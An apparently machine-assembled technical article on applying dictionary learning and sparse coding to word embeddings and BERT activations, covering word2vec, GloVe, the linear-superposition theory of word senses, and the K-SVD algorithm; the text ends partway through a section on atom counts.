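# Dictionary learning on word embeddings and early transformer activations

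## Background: word vectors and sparse coding

Dictionary learning, also known as sparse coding, is a family of methods that rewrite each data point as a weighted sum of a few directions from a shared set. Between about 2012 and 2022, researchers applied these methods to the vectors that language models use to represent words. Each vector is a list of a few hundred numbers, which usually have no clear meaning individually. The researchers hoped that the shared directions would be easier to interpret. For example, they hoped to split the vector for "tie" into a clothing component, which the vectors for "shoe" and "jacket" also contain, and a component for sports results. Since 2023, the same idea has become familiar through sparse autoencoders, small neural networks that interpretability researchers train on the internal vectors of large language models.

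### Word vectors from co-occurrence

A word embedding, or word vector, is a list of numbers that a program learns from the contexts in which a word appears in a large body of text. This approach relies on the distributional hypothesis, an old idea in linguistics that words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar contexts. Each word gets exactly one vector. Most of the vectors that researchers later decomposed came from two methods, word2vec and GloVe.

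Word2vec came out of Google in January 2013, when Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, showed that a very simple model could learn good vectors from 1.6 billion words in less than a day. Its best-known variant, skip-gram, moves a window along the text and predicts the neighbours of the word in the middle. Every vocabulary item has two vectors, a word vector w for when it sits in the middle and a context vector c for when it appears as a neighbour. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, give the probability of a neighbour as

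p(neighbour | word) = exp(w · c) / Σ exp(w · c′)

Here w · c is the inner product (the two vectors multiplied coordinate by coordinate, then summed), and the sum runs over the context vectors c′ of the whole vocabulary. Training adjusts all the vectors to raise the average log probability of the real neighbours. Since a vocabulary can hold a hundred thousand to ten million words, the sum is slow to compute, and the paper offers a faster substitute called negative sampling. For each real neighbour, the program draws a few random words, and the model learns to give real pairs a high inner product and random pairs a low one.

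Words with similar neighbours end up with similar vectors. More surprisingly, differences between vectors also carry meaning. For example, the word vector nearest to "Madrid" − "Spain" + "France" is "Paris". Relations between words seemed to correspond to directions in the space, which later prompted people to look for such directions automatically.

GloVe starts from a table of counts instead of a moving window. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, motivate it with the words "ice" and "steam". In a corpus of six billion words, "solid" is 8.9 times as probable near "ice" as near "steam", while for "gas" the ratio is 0.085. "Water" goes with both and "fashion" with neither, and their ratios are close to 1 (1.36 and 0.96). So the ratio picks out what distinguishes the two words and cancels the rest. To build this into the vectors, GloVe fits

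w · c + b + b′ ≈ log(number of times the two words co-occur)

for every pair that co-occurs at all, where b and b′ are single numbers that mostly absorb how common each word is. The fit minimises squared error, with less weight on rare pairs because their counts are noisy. A difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so in an ideal fit the vector "ice" minus "steam" has an inner product of about 2.2 with the context vector of "solid", about −2.5 with that of "gas", and nearly zero with that of "fashion".

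### Contextual activations

With only one vector per word, the vector for "tie" has to represent the garment, the drawn match and the act of fastening. Transformers removed this limitation. A transformer is a neural network that passes a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) through a stack of layers, each of which mixes in information from the other tokens in the text. The most important transformer here is BERT. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained it largely by picking 15% of the tokens in a text, hiding most of those, and having the network predict the originals from the words on both sides.

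The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers and represents each token with 768 numbers. It starts with a fixed vector for the token, much like a word embedding, and adds one vector for the token's position and another for which of two input sentences it belongs to. Each layer then computes a new vector from the previous layer's output. A single occurrence of "tie" therefore has an input vector and twelve more, one from each layer, and those twelve differ in another sentence. They are contextual activations, which depend on the word, the surrounding text and the layer.

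Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured how much a word's vector changes with context in BERT, GPT-2 and an older network called ELMo. The paper collected sentences that share a word, such as one about a panda dog running on a road and one about a dog going after bacon, and compared the word's vectors across them. It used cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and subtracted the average similarity of randomly chosen words. This correction is necessary because the vectors lie in a narrow cone; in the last layer of GPT-2, the vectors of even two random words point in almost the same direction. After the correction, a word's vectors were less similar to each other in higher layers. On average, a single fixed vector could account for less than 5% of the variation in a word's activations, even in the best case.

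The variation in a word's vectors across contexts seems to come from the variety of those contexts rather than from the word having multiple senses. Ethayarajh found some of the greatest variation in words like "the", "of" and "to", which hardly have multiple senses. A dictionary for contextual activations therefore has much more to describe than a dictionary for word embeddings, where each word is one point.

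### Why single coordinates need not mean anything

Nothing in the training of word2vec or GloVe encourages the kind of word vector that would be simplest to interpret, in which each coordinate has its own meaning, such as gender for the 17th or size for the 40th. The reason follows from a short calculation.

Suppose a word has the vector w = (5, 0) and a context word has c = (2, 1). Their inner product is 5 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 10. Rotating the plane by about 53 degrees sends each point (x, y) to (0.6x − 0.8y, 0.8x + 0.6y). The word vector becomes (3, 4) and the context vector becomes (0.4, 2.2). Their inner product is still 10 (3 × 0.4 + 4 × 2.2), but the word vector now has two nonzero coordinates instead of one.

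The same holds in any number of dimensions. Applying the same rotation to all word and context vectors leaves every inner product unchanged, and both training objectives depend on the vectors only through inner products (GloVe's extra terms b and b′ are plain numbers, which a rotation doesn't change). The rotated vectors therefore score exactly as well as the originals, so neither objective favors one set of axes over another.

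The freedom extends beyond rotation. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, point out that any invertible matrix can be used to stretch and shear the word vectors, provided the context vectors undergo the compensating transformation. For 300-dimensional vectors, the training objective therefore leaves 90,000 numbers undetermined. Rotations also preserve the cosines between word vectors, so embeddings that differ only by a rotation are interchangeable for most practical purposes. Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings*, note that penalising long vectors during training still leaves all the rotations, which don't change any vector's length. They prove that fixing as many context vectors as there are dimensions makes the solution unique, but those vectors can take any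 linearly independent values, so the resulting coordinates are arbitrary.

Zobnin (2017), in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, shows that if two training runs agree on the cosines between words, their vectors differ by something close to a rotation. Zobnin compared two models trained on the Russian Wikipedia by listing the words with the most extreme values on each coordinate. The two models' lists overlapped much less on the raw coordinates than on the leading axes that Zobnin recomputed from the data, so a label given to a raw coordinate may no longer fit after retraining.

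The argument shows that the objective favours no particular axes, but some coordinate may still line up with a concept by chance. It also does not apply unchanged to BERT, whose layers include steps that rescale each coordinate separately. Still, it suggests looking for directions defined by the data instead of relying on individual coordinates. When all the word vectors rotate together, a direction that separates "king" from "queen" rotates with them and still separates the two words. This approach requires a method for finding such directions.

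### The sparse coding problem

Put the word vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix X, with one column per word. Sparse coding looks for two other matrices, D and A, whose product comes close to X. In the form that Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, used for word embeddings, the problem is to minimise

‖X − DA‖² + λ · (sum of the absolute values in A) + τ‖D‖²

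Each column of the dictionary D is a dictionary element, a direction in the same space as the word vectors. Elements are also called atoms, factors or features, depending on the paper. Each column of A is the code of one word, a list of the weights by which the elements are multiplied before being added together. The first term is the squared distance between the word vectors and their reconstructions.

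The second term is the L1 penalty. It grows in proportion to the absolute size of each weight, which drives many weights to exactly zero. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, so a higher λ gives sparser codes and a worse fit. The last term limits the length of the dictionary elements. Without such a limit, doubling the length of every element and halving every weight would cut the penalty in half without changing the reconstruction.

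A dictionary is overcomplete if it has more elements than the vectors have dimensions. Codes are then no longer unique, as ordinary coordinates are. Many different codes can reconstruct the same vector, and the sparsity penalty determines which one is used. The advantage is that the dictionary can represent more directions than the space has axes, and these directions need not be at right angles.

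Two variations come up repeatedly. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2016) drops the L1 penalty and makes each code k-sparse, with at most k nonzero weights. It also fixes every element at length one, which deals with the scaling problem. *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) requires non-negative weights, so a code can add an element but never subtract it. This makes elements easier to read, because one element no longer has to stand for different things at its positive and negative ends. However, a true pair of opposites may need two elements.

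The usual method is alternating optimisation, which finds the best sparse code for every word while holding the dictionary fixed, then improves the dictionary while holding the codes fixed, and repeats. The problem as a whole is not convex, so a run can settle on a solution that is only locally the best, and a different starting point may lead to a different dictionary. Arora and colleagues describe the procedure as related to clustering. With k = 1 each word belongs to a single element, as in ordinary clustering, and with a larger k it can belong to several.

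Sparse coding may find meaningful directions, even though nothing in the formula refers to meaning, because it reuses each element across many words. Arora and colleagues make this argument for word senses. There are far fewer elements than words, so a typical element has to help reconstruct many words, and an element used for "tie", "shoe" and "jacket" presumably lies along something those vectors have in common. But an element could just as well capture word frequency or a quirk of the corpus, and the only way to tell is to inspect it.

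Sparse coding does at least escape the rotation problem. If one rotates all the word vectors, the same rotation applied to the dictionary gives the same reconstruction error with the same codes. The codes therefore do not depend on which way the axes happened to point. (Stretching and shearing are another matter, since they change distances and with them the best solution.)

### A small example by hand

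Take the vector x = (3, 4) from the rotation above, and a dictionary of three directions, each of length one:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.6, 0.8)

With d₁ and d₂ alone there is only one way to write x, namely 3d₁ + 4d₂. The third element makes the dictionary overcomplete, and now there are infinitely many ways. A dense one uses all three elements:

x = 1.5d₁ + 2d₂ + 2.5d₃

To check, the first coordinate is 1.5 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 3 and the second is 2 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 4. A sparse one uses a single element:

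x = 5d₃

Both codes are exact, so the reconstruction error is zero for each, but their L1 penalties differ. The absolute weights add up to 6 in the dense code and 5 in the sparse one (and to 7 for 3d₁ + 4d₂), and 5 is the lowest total for any exact code. Before the rotation, this word lay along a single axis. The rotation moved that axis to d₃, so the sparse code also recovers the structure that the rotation had hidden.

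Even in this example, the L1 penalty makes the coefficient too small, although the code still uses the right element. With the dictionary fixed and λ = 1, minimising the squared error plus the penalty gives 4.5d₃ instead of 5d₃, because lowering the coefficient by 0.5 adds 0.25 to the squared error but reduces the penalty by 0.5. A k-sparse code with k = 1 would give the full 5, but someone has to choose k beforehand, and the same k applies to every word.

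### Origins and timeline

Sparse coding in this form comes from neuroscience. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field trained a dictionary of 192 elements on 16 by 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenes. Most of the elements became small, oriented patterns similar to those that simple cells in the visual cortex respond to. Principal component analysis, the standard method for finding directions of high variance, does not produce such patterns. The algorithm also recovered the known components of artificial images, even when those components were not at right angles to each other. The follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), examined dictionaries with more elements than the input has effective dimensions. In these dictionaries, overlapping elements compete, and only those needed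 for a given image stay active.

The language work began some fifteen years later. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) divides the early attempts into those that retrain the embeddings under a constraint and those that process finished vectors. The main steps were these:

- 2012: Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell introduce non-negative sparse embedding, which derives sparse word vectors from corpus counts.
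- 2013 and 2014: word2vec and GloVe make good dense vectors cheap and widely available.
- 2015: Faruqui and colleagues apply overcomplete sparse coding to finished vectors. Luo and colleagues modify skip-gram itself so that its vectors come out non-negative.
- 2016: Arora and colleagues use k-sparse coding to separate the senses of a word, and call the elements they find discourse atoms.
- 2017: Subramanian and colleagues train SPINE, a sparse autoencoder for word vectors.
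- 2019: Zhang and colleagues name and catalogue the elements of a non-negative dictionary as word factors.
- 2021: Yun and colleagues move from word embeddings to contextual activations, with a single dictionary of "transformer factors" for all the layers of BERT.
- 2022: researchers test sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true directions they know in advance.

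## Why a word's vector is close to a weighted sum of its sense vectors

Splitting the vector for "tie" into a clothing part and a sports part presupposes that the vector contains such parts. Arora and colleagues make this idea precise with a thought experiment. Suppose someone goes through the whole corpus and relabels every use of "tie" by hand, writing tie1 for the garment, tie2 for the drawn match and tie3 for the act of fastening. Training on the relabelled text would give each label a vector of its own, a sense vector. The claim is that the ordinary vector, trained on the unlabelled text, satisfies

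v(tie) ≈ α₁ v(tie1) + α₂ v(tie2) + α₃ v(tie3)

with non-negative weights. It is not obvious that this should hold. Word2vec and GloVe fit exponentials and logarithms of co-occurrence statistics, and the solution to such a fit need not be an average of anything.

### A model of how text arises

The argument starts from a simplified model of text that Arora, Li and colleagues (2015) introduced in *RAND-WALK*. At every point in a text there is a discourse vector c, which represents what the text is about at that point. The model produces word w with probability

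p(w | c) = exp(c · v_w) / Z_c

where Z_c, the partition function, is the sum of exp(c · v) over the whole vocabulary, as in the skip-gram formula. Words whose vectors point in roughly the same direction as c are likely, so a discourse vector that points towards clothing tends to produce "shoe" and "jacket". After each word, c takes a small random step. Neighbouring words therefore come from nearly the same discourse, and in this model that is the only reason why words co-occur.

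In the original version, c wanders over the unit sphere, and the word vectors point evenly in all directions, a property known as isotropy. Under these assumptions Z_c is almost the same number for nearly every c. Turning c makes some terms of the sum larger and others smaller, and in a large vocabulary the changes nearly cancel. For a vocabulary of N words, the typical deviation is a fraction of roughly 1/√N. With Z_c constant, one can average over the unknown discourse vectors exactly, and the result is a simple formula:

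PMI(w, w′) ≈ v_w · v_w′ / d

Here d is the number of dimensions, and PMI (pointwise mutual information) is the logarithm of how many times more often two words co-occur than they would by chance. The formula explains why a few hundred dimensions can summarise a huge table of co-occurrences. The approximation is loose, and Arora and colleagues note in *RAND-WALK* that the error can be as large as the main term.

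### From contexts to word vectors

To deal with word senses, Arora and colleagues change the model slightly. They draw c from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ, a matrix that describes which directions of discourse are common. The model draws a single c for each window of n words, then draws the words independently given c, so word order and grammar have no effect. Because c can now have any length, the assumption about the partition function becomes Z_c ≈ Z exp(‖c‖²) for some constant Z.

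Theorem 1 says that, under these assumptions,

v_w ≈ A u_w

where u_w is the average context of w. To compute it, average the word vectors within each window that contains w, then average the results over all such windows. The matrix A is the same for every word.

The proof estimates c in two ways. If we know only that the window contains w, Bayes' rule gives c a probability proportional to

exp(v_w · c − cᵀ(½Σ⁻¹ + I)c)

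The word contributes the linear term, while the Gaussian and the partition function contribute the quadratic ones. This is again a Gaussian, with mean (Σ⁻¹ + 2I)⁻¹ v_w. If we know all n words in the window, their linear terms add up and the partition function enters n times, so the mean becomes (Σ⁻¹ + 2nI)⁻¹ multiplied by the sum of the n word vectors. Averaging this second estimate over all windows that contain w has to give the first one. Setting them equal and solving for v_w gives

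A = n(Σ⁻¹ + 2I)(Σ⁻¹ + 2nI)⁻¹

If the partition function Z_c changed irregularly with c, the exponent would not be quadratic, and the best estimate of c would no longer be a linear function of the word vectors.

For a window of n words, the matrix A multiplies a vector's component along each direction by (n + 2nλ)/(1 + 2nλ), where λ is the variance of the discourse vectors in that direction. When n is 20, this factor is about 1.5 for λ = 1 and about 15 for λ = 0.01, so A reduces the relative weight of the directions that all discourses share. In practice, these are the directions of words like "with", "as" and "the", which appear in every window and pull every average towards themselves. Arora and colleagues sorted 1,000 Wikipedia windows containing "access" into five clusters, and the words nearest to one cluster's centre were "and", "a", "to" and "the". After they applied A to the centre,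 the nearest words were "access", "accessible", "allowing" and "provide".

### Weights equal to the share of uses

Theorem 2 follows almost at once. Suppose w has two senses, which occur f₁ and f₂ times. As the corpus grows, the word's vector approaches

f₁/(f₁ + f₂) · v(sense 1) + f₂/(f₁ + f₂) · v(sense 2)

The windows that contain w fall into two groups, one for each sense. The average over all these windows is the average of the two group averages, weighted by group size. Since A is linear, it maps this overall average to the same weighted average of the mapped group averages, which are the sense vectors by Theorem 1. The same argument works for any number of senses.

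The proof assumes a long corpus and keeps the vectors of all other words fixed while the sense vectors are trained. To connect the result to real embeddings, Arora and colleagues calculate that GloVe and word2vec produce the model's vectors multiplied by another fixed matrix, which in practice is close to a multiple of the identity. This multiplication is also linear, so it does not change the weights.

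The proof applies the model both to the whole word and to its separate senses, but does not address the fact that the model cannot hold exactly for both. The probability of "tie" is the sum of the probabilities of its senses, and a sum of exponentials is not the exponential of a single inner product. At c = 0, two senses would each contribute exp(0) = 1, for a total of 2, but the whole word should contribute only 1. The weights in Theorem 2 are therefore exact for averages of contexts, but only approximate for vectors fitted to co-occurrence counts.

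Take a word with three senses that make up 60, 30 and 10 percent of its uses, and suppose that the sense vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other. Using the senses as axes, the word's vector is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Its length is √(0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) ≈ 0.68, and dividing each weight by the length gives the cosine between the word and each sense:

| Share of uses | Cosine with the word's vector |
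|---|---|
| 60% | 0.88 |
| 30% | 0.44 |
| 10% | 0.15 |

The rarest sense is barely detectable in the word's vector, with a cosine of only 0.15. Two random directions in 300 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.06, so 0.15 is larger than expected for a random pair. But if the 68,000 words in a vocabulary had random directions, several hundred would be at least that close to the word's vector by chance.

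Real senses are often related, and the theorem doesn't require their vectors to be at right angles, as *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) points out. If the rarest sense had a cosine of 0.5 with the most common one, its cosine with the word would rise to about 0.55. But almost all of that would come from its similarity to the common sense, so the rare sense would be no easier to find.

### Testing the theory

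Arora and colleagues first tested Theorem 1, using GloVe vectors. They sampled paragraphs from Wikipedia and represented every 20-word window by a weighted average of its word vectors, with lower weights for frequent words. They then averaged over all the windows centred on a given word to get that word's average context. They fitted a single matrix A on two thirds of the words and used it to predict the vectors of the remaining third. The average cosine between predicted and actual vectors was 0.94 with 250,000 paragraphs and 0.96 with a million. Without the matrix it was about 0.58, so they abandoned the original model, in which A is the identity.

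This result may be more useful than the model behind it, because the proof of Theorem 2 requires only that a single linear map takes average contexts to word vectors, whatever the reason, and here such a map works on words not used to fit it. But some of the agreement is probably automatic, since each window is centred on the word and the average seems to include the word's own vector. The test also does not involve senses, and a cosine of 0.96 leaves an error of about 28% of the vector's length (√(1 − 0.96²) ≈ 0.28), which is more than the whole contribution of the 10 percent sense in the example.

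Testing Theorem 2 directly requires words whose senses are known. Arora and colleagues created such words using an old technique from computational linguistics. They picked random pairs of words and replaced every occurrence of either word with a new pseudoword, as if "banana" and "door" were one word with two meanings. They then trained vectors for the pseudowords, keeping the vectors of all other words fixed, and compared the results with the theorem's predictions from the original pairs of vectors. They did this for GloVe and for SN, an embedding method derived from the random-walk model.

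| Pairs merged | Cosine, GloVe | Cosine, SN | Relative error, GloVe | Relative error, SN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| 30,000 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

The last row is an extreme case because merging 30,000 pairs uses up 60,000 words, most of the vocabulary, so nearly every context consists of pseudowords too. It is surprising that so much of the structure remains. The theory's own embedding method does much worse than GloVe at 1,000 pairs, which is a little awkward for the theory.

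Random pairs are an easy case because their meanings are unrelated. Many real senses are related, like "bank" for the institution and for its building. The third test therefore used real senses from WordNet, a dictionary database with definitions and example sentences for each sense of a word. Arora and colleagues turned the text for each sense into a vector by averaging the vectors of its words and applying the matrix A. They then measured how close the word's vector was to the span of its sense vectors, which is the set of all their weighted sums. The average cosine was between 0.72 and 0.76, depending on the embedding method.

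By chance, the span of three random directions in 300 dimensions would give a cosine of about 0.1. Real text gives higher values. *Geometry of Polysemy* (Mu, Bhat and Viswanath, 2016) compared the vector of "typhoon" with three-dimensional summaries of random Wikipedia contexts and found an average of 0.305. The WordNet figure is far above both. But a span allows any weights, including negative ones, so the test cannot confirm the weights in Theorem 2. It also doesn't show that the word's vector contains every sense, since a good match with the most common sense alone could produce a high cosine.

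### How much of a rare sense remains

None of these tests settles the weights, and the paper itself changed its answer. The first version, from 2016, gave rare senses much more weight than the published one. It treated an ambiguous word as a merger of two unrelated words, where the second is r times as frequent as the first. Consider a word like "shoe" that occurs only near the first of them. It co-occurs with the merged word exactly as often as before, but the merged word is more frequent by a factor of 1 + r, so the PMI falls by log(1 + r). For neighbours of the second word, the PMI falls by log(1 + 1/r). A vector fitted to these lowered values comes out as approximately

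(1 − a₁ log(1 + r)) · v₁ + (1 − a₂ log(1 + 1/r)) · v₂

where a₁ and a₂ are small constants. Suppose the second sense is a hundred times rarer than the first. The logarithm is then only about 4.6, and with a₂ = 0.1 the rare sense keeps a weight of 0.54. Under Theorem 2 it gets about 0.01. Extending the formula to the three senses in the earlier example, with all constants at 0.2, gives cosines of 0.69, 0.59 and 0.42, so the rarest sense would be easy to see.

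This derivation also relies on strong assumptions. The two original vectors must be at right angles, no other word can co-occur with both, and one sense can be at most a few hundred times as frequent as the other. The version published in 2018 instead uses the proportional weights of Theorem 2, though a later passage still alludes to the logarithm.

The pseudoword test doesn't easily distinguish the two formulas. When one word of a pair is nine times as frequent as the other, Theorem 2 predicts a vector made up almost entirely of the frequent word's vector. If the true weights were the logarithmic ones, again with constants of 0.2, the cosine with that prediction would be 0.92, about the same as GloVe's.

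Yaghoobzadeh, Kann and colleagues (2019) provide better evidence in *Probing for Semantic Classes*, with an experiment close to the original thought experiment. They labelled senses using existing Wikipedia links instead of labelling them by hand. If "apple" links to the company's page, it counts as an organisation, and if it links to the fruit's page, it counts as food. With 34 such classes and a corpus of 550 million tokens, they trained ordinary word vectors and also a separate vector for each word in each class. They then added up each word's class vectors, once weighted by frequency, as in Theorem 2, and once with equal weights.

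Finally, they trained classifiers to predict a word's classes from its vector. The F1 scores below, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1, are for 300-dimensional skip-gram vectors.

| Vector | Small neural network | Logistic regression | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency-weighted sum | 0.752 | 0.699 | 0.728 |
| Ordinary word vector | 0.787 | 0.745 | 0.730 |
| Equal-weight sum | 0.832 | 0.800 | 0.765 |

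If ordinary vectors were frequency-weighted sums, the first two rows should be about equal. With two of the three classifiers, the ordinary vectors do clearly better, which suggests that they retain more of the rare senses than Theorem 2 allows. They still do worse than the equally weighted vectors, and Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues conclude that a single vector generally represents frequent senses well and rare ones poorly. The logarithmic formula is consistent with this pattern, but the evidence is indirect. The classifiers measure how easily a class can be read from a vector, which depends on more than the weights. For example, the separately trained class vectors may differ in length.

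The additive form of the claim has decent support, but the exact weights are doubtful. This is mildly encouraging for recovering senses from vectors, because proportional weights are the pessimistic case.

### Senses as directions shared by contexts

Mu and colleagues look for an ambiguous word's senses in the sentences around it instead of in its vector. They found that the vectors of the words in a sentence lie mostly in a few dimensions. In contexts of about 21 words, the four main directions nearly always captured at least half of the variation, compared with the 20% they would expect for a random collection of words. They therefore represent each context by a subspace (a plane, or its equivalent in three to five dimensions) instead of an average.

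They hypothesized that all the subspaces for one sense of a word roughly share a direction, which represents that sense. For "typhoon", which has only one sense, the average cosine between the word's vector and the subspaces of its 14,829 contexts was 0.693, compared with 0.305 for random contexts. For "crane", the subspaces of contexts about birds share one direction, and those of contexts about machines share another. To find such directions without labels, they adapted k-means clustering to subspaces. With five clusters, the method split the uses of "Columbia" into the Canadian province, the record company, the university, the district and the river.

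This is compatible with the additive theory, since contexts can meet in a direction while the word's own vector is a weighted sum. Mu and colleagues work on one word at a time and need the corpus, so they can pick up fine distinctions such as "air" in the sense of a live broadcast. Decomposing finished vectors needs no corpus, but it can only express senses through directions that many words share.

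### Why word vectors have linear structure at all

A weighted sum of senses is one kind of linear structure, and analogies such as "king" − "man" + "woman" ≈ "queen" are another. The original random-walk paper also offered an explanation for analogies, and later theorists have mostly criticized its assumptions.

Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, object that the model gives each word a single vector, whereas word2vec learns separate word and context vectors. If the two were equal, the table of PMI values would have to be positive semi-definite (no direction could have a negative eigenvalue), and for typical corpora it isn't. Their own explanation does without any assumption about how word vectors spread out in space and relies on paraphrase instead. "King" paraphrases the pair "man" and "royal" if the same words tend to appear around "king" as around the two together.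 They prove that

v(king) = v(man) + v(royal) + error

and give the error explicitly. Part of it measures how imperfect the paraphrase is, and the rest measures how far "man" and "royal" are from occurring independently. The reason for the addition is that PMI is a logarithm. If "man" doubles the chance of seeing some context word and "royal" multiplies it by ten, then together, if they act independently, they multiply it by twenty, and the logarithms add. A later reply, *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021), rejects this account.

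Even if the account were right, it would not explain sums of senses. A king is both a man and royal, so the two effects multiply. But a given "tie" is either a garment or a drawn match, so the word's contexts are a mixture of two kinds, and probabilities in a mixture are averaged. Theorem 2 covers this second case, so vector addition seems to have two separate origins.

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues raised a more basic objection to isotropy in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025). If word vectors had no preferred directions, all the relevant eigenvalues of the PMI table would be equal, but in Wikipedia data they vary widely. This objection also affects the Gaussian version of the model, because its assumption about the partition function requires the word vectors to be somewhat isotropic. It affects the averaging argument for Theorem 2 less, because the linear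 map used in that argument can be measured directly.

Their alternative describes each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and male or female. In the simplest version, each attribute multiplies the rate at which two words co-occur by 1 + s if the words agree on it and by 1 − s if they differ, where s is the attribute's strength. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum with one term per attribute. A word's vector is then a constant plus one fixed vector for each attribute, added for yes and subtracted for no. "King" and "man" differ only in royalty, as do "queen" and "woman", so the vector difference is the same for both pairs and the analogy holds exactly.

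The model also explains why analogies persist even when one removes all direct co-occurrences of the paired words, such as "king" with "queen" and "man" with "woman". Korchinski and colleagues confirmed this on Wikipedia data, where accuracy barely fell. In their model, most of the evidence about gender comes from how each word co-occurs with all the other words, so removing the pairs takes away only a tiny part of it.

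Related work extends this kind of theory towards modern language models. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) argues that concepts emerge as principal components of the training data's statistics. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) also studies how word statistics determine the geometry inside a model.

The attribute model supports the idea behind sparse coding that meaningful directions exist and that word vectors are sums of them. But every word has a value for every attribute, so the model's natural code is dense rather than sparse. The model also can't yet handle ambiguous words, and Korchinski and colleagues give "bank" as an example.

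## Recovering word senses as discourse atoms

According to Theorem 2, the vector for "tie" is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors for its senses. We can't recover the sense vectors from this sum alone. With three senses in 300 dimensions, we could pick any vectors for the garment and the drawn match, then choose the third to make the sum come out right. Even if we know the weights, we have only 300 equations for 900 unknowns.

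### One dictionary for the whole vocabulary

Arora and colleagues get around this by applying k-sparse coding to all the words at once. Each word has its own weights, but the whole vocabulary shares one dictionary, whose elements are the discourse atoms.

This makes the problem much more constrained. A vocabulary of 60,000 words in 300 dimensions consists of 18 million numbers. With 2,000 atoms and five weights per word, the dictionary and codes contain only 900,000 numbers in total, plus the choice of atoms for each word. The average atom must be used in the codes of 150 words, so an atom that suits only "tie" is a waste.

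Suppose the dictionary had a single atom for clothing and football results combined. It would fit "tie", but "shoe" would need another atom to cancel out the football part, and "goalless" would need one to cancel out the clothing part. Separate atoms for the two meanings would give a sparser description overall. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives a similar example. Someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day might invent one word for the pair, but would then need a word for "no sidewalk" to describe a tree standing alone.

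They also prove that only one dictionary is possible under certain conditions. Suppose every vector is exactly a sum of at most K elements with non-negative weights, no small group of elements comes close to cancelling out, and the data include enough varied examples of every combination of K elements. Then any other well-behaved dictionary of the same size that reproduces the data exactly, with at most K elements per vector, has the same elements, possibly in a different order. A smaller dictionary would need at least 2K elements for some of the vectors.

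Word embeddings fall far short of these conditions. There are about 265 trillion ways to choose five atoms out of 2,000, but only 60,000 words, and the atoms only approximate those words' embeddings. The theorem helps explain why sharing a dictionary works, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular set of atoms is the only good one.

The random-walk model gives a reason to expect the dictionary's atoms to correspond to word senses, which uniqueness alone does not guarantee. In this model, directions correspond to discourses. The clothing discourse makes the garment sense of "tie" likely, along with "shoe" and "jacket", so the discourse vector should have a high inner product with the vector for that sense and can stand in for it. The method therefore uses the topics in which a word occurs as proxies for its senses. Arora and colleagues found that a direction typically concentrates its probability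 on about 100 words, so people can usually tell what an atom is about from the words nearest to it.

### How k-SVD works

To find the atoms, Arora and colleagues used K-SVD, an algorithm from signal processing. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) designed it in *K-SVD* as a generalisation of k-means clustering. The K in the name is the total number of dictionary elements, while k in this section is the number that each word may use. The algorithm optimises by alternating between a coding step and a dictionary step.

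The coding step has to find k atoms for each word. Nobody can check 265 trillion combinations per word, so the usual choice is a greedy procedure called orthogonal matching pursuit:

1. Pick the atom that lies closest to the word vector in direction.
2. Give it the weight that fits the vector best, and subtract the result. The remainder is the residual.
3. Pick the atom closest to the residual.
4. Recompute the weights of all the atoms picked so far to fit the original vector as well as possible, and calculate the new residual.
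5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the word has k atoms.

Greedy selection can pick the wrong elements. The dictionary in the earlier example has elements d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). If a word's vector is an equal mix of two senses, d₁ + d₂ = (1, 1), its inner products with these elements are 1, 1 and 1.4, so the procedure picks d₃ first, with a weight of 1.4. The residual is (0.16, −0.12), which is closest to d₁, and recomputing the weights gives 1.25d₃ + 0.25d₁. This reconstructs the vector exactly, but it omits one of the two senses, d₂, and puts most of the weight on d₃, which lies between them.

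The dictionary step updates the atoms one at a time. To update a clothing atom, the algorithm takes only the words whose codes currently use it, and subtracts the contributions of the other atoms from each word's vector. A singular value decomposition (the SVD in the name) then finds the single direction and the weight for each word that together fit the remainders with the smallest squared error. This direction becomes the new clothing atom, and the algorithm moves on to the next atom, using the updated weights. If it included the whole vocabulary, nearly every word would end up with some weight on clothing, and the codes would no longer be sparse.

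When k = 1 and every weight is fixed at 1, the best atom for each cluster is the average of its word vectors, as in k-means.

The dictionary step never increases the error, but the greedy coding step can. Aharon and colleagues still saw the algorithm converge in all their experiments. They got better results when they replaced rarely used atoms, and one of any two nearly identical atoms, with the data point the dictionary reconstructed worst. They also tested the algorithm on 1,500 artificial data points in 20 dimensions, each a combination of three of 50 hidden elements. It recovered more of these elements than two older algorithms did.

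### Why 2,000 atoms, and why five per word

Arora and colleagues used their own SN method to train 300-dimensional word vectors on 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They settled on about 2,000 atoms and k = 5.

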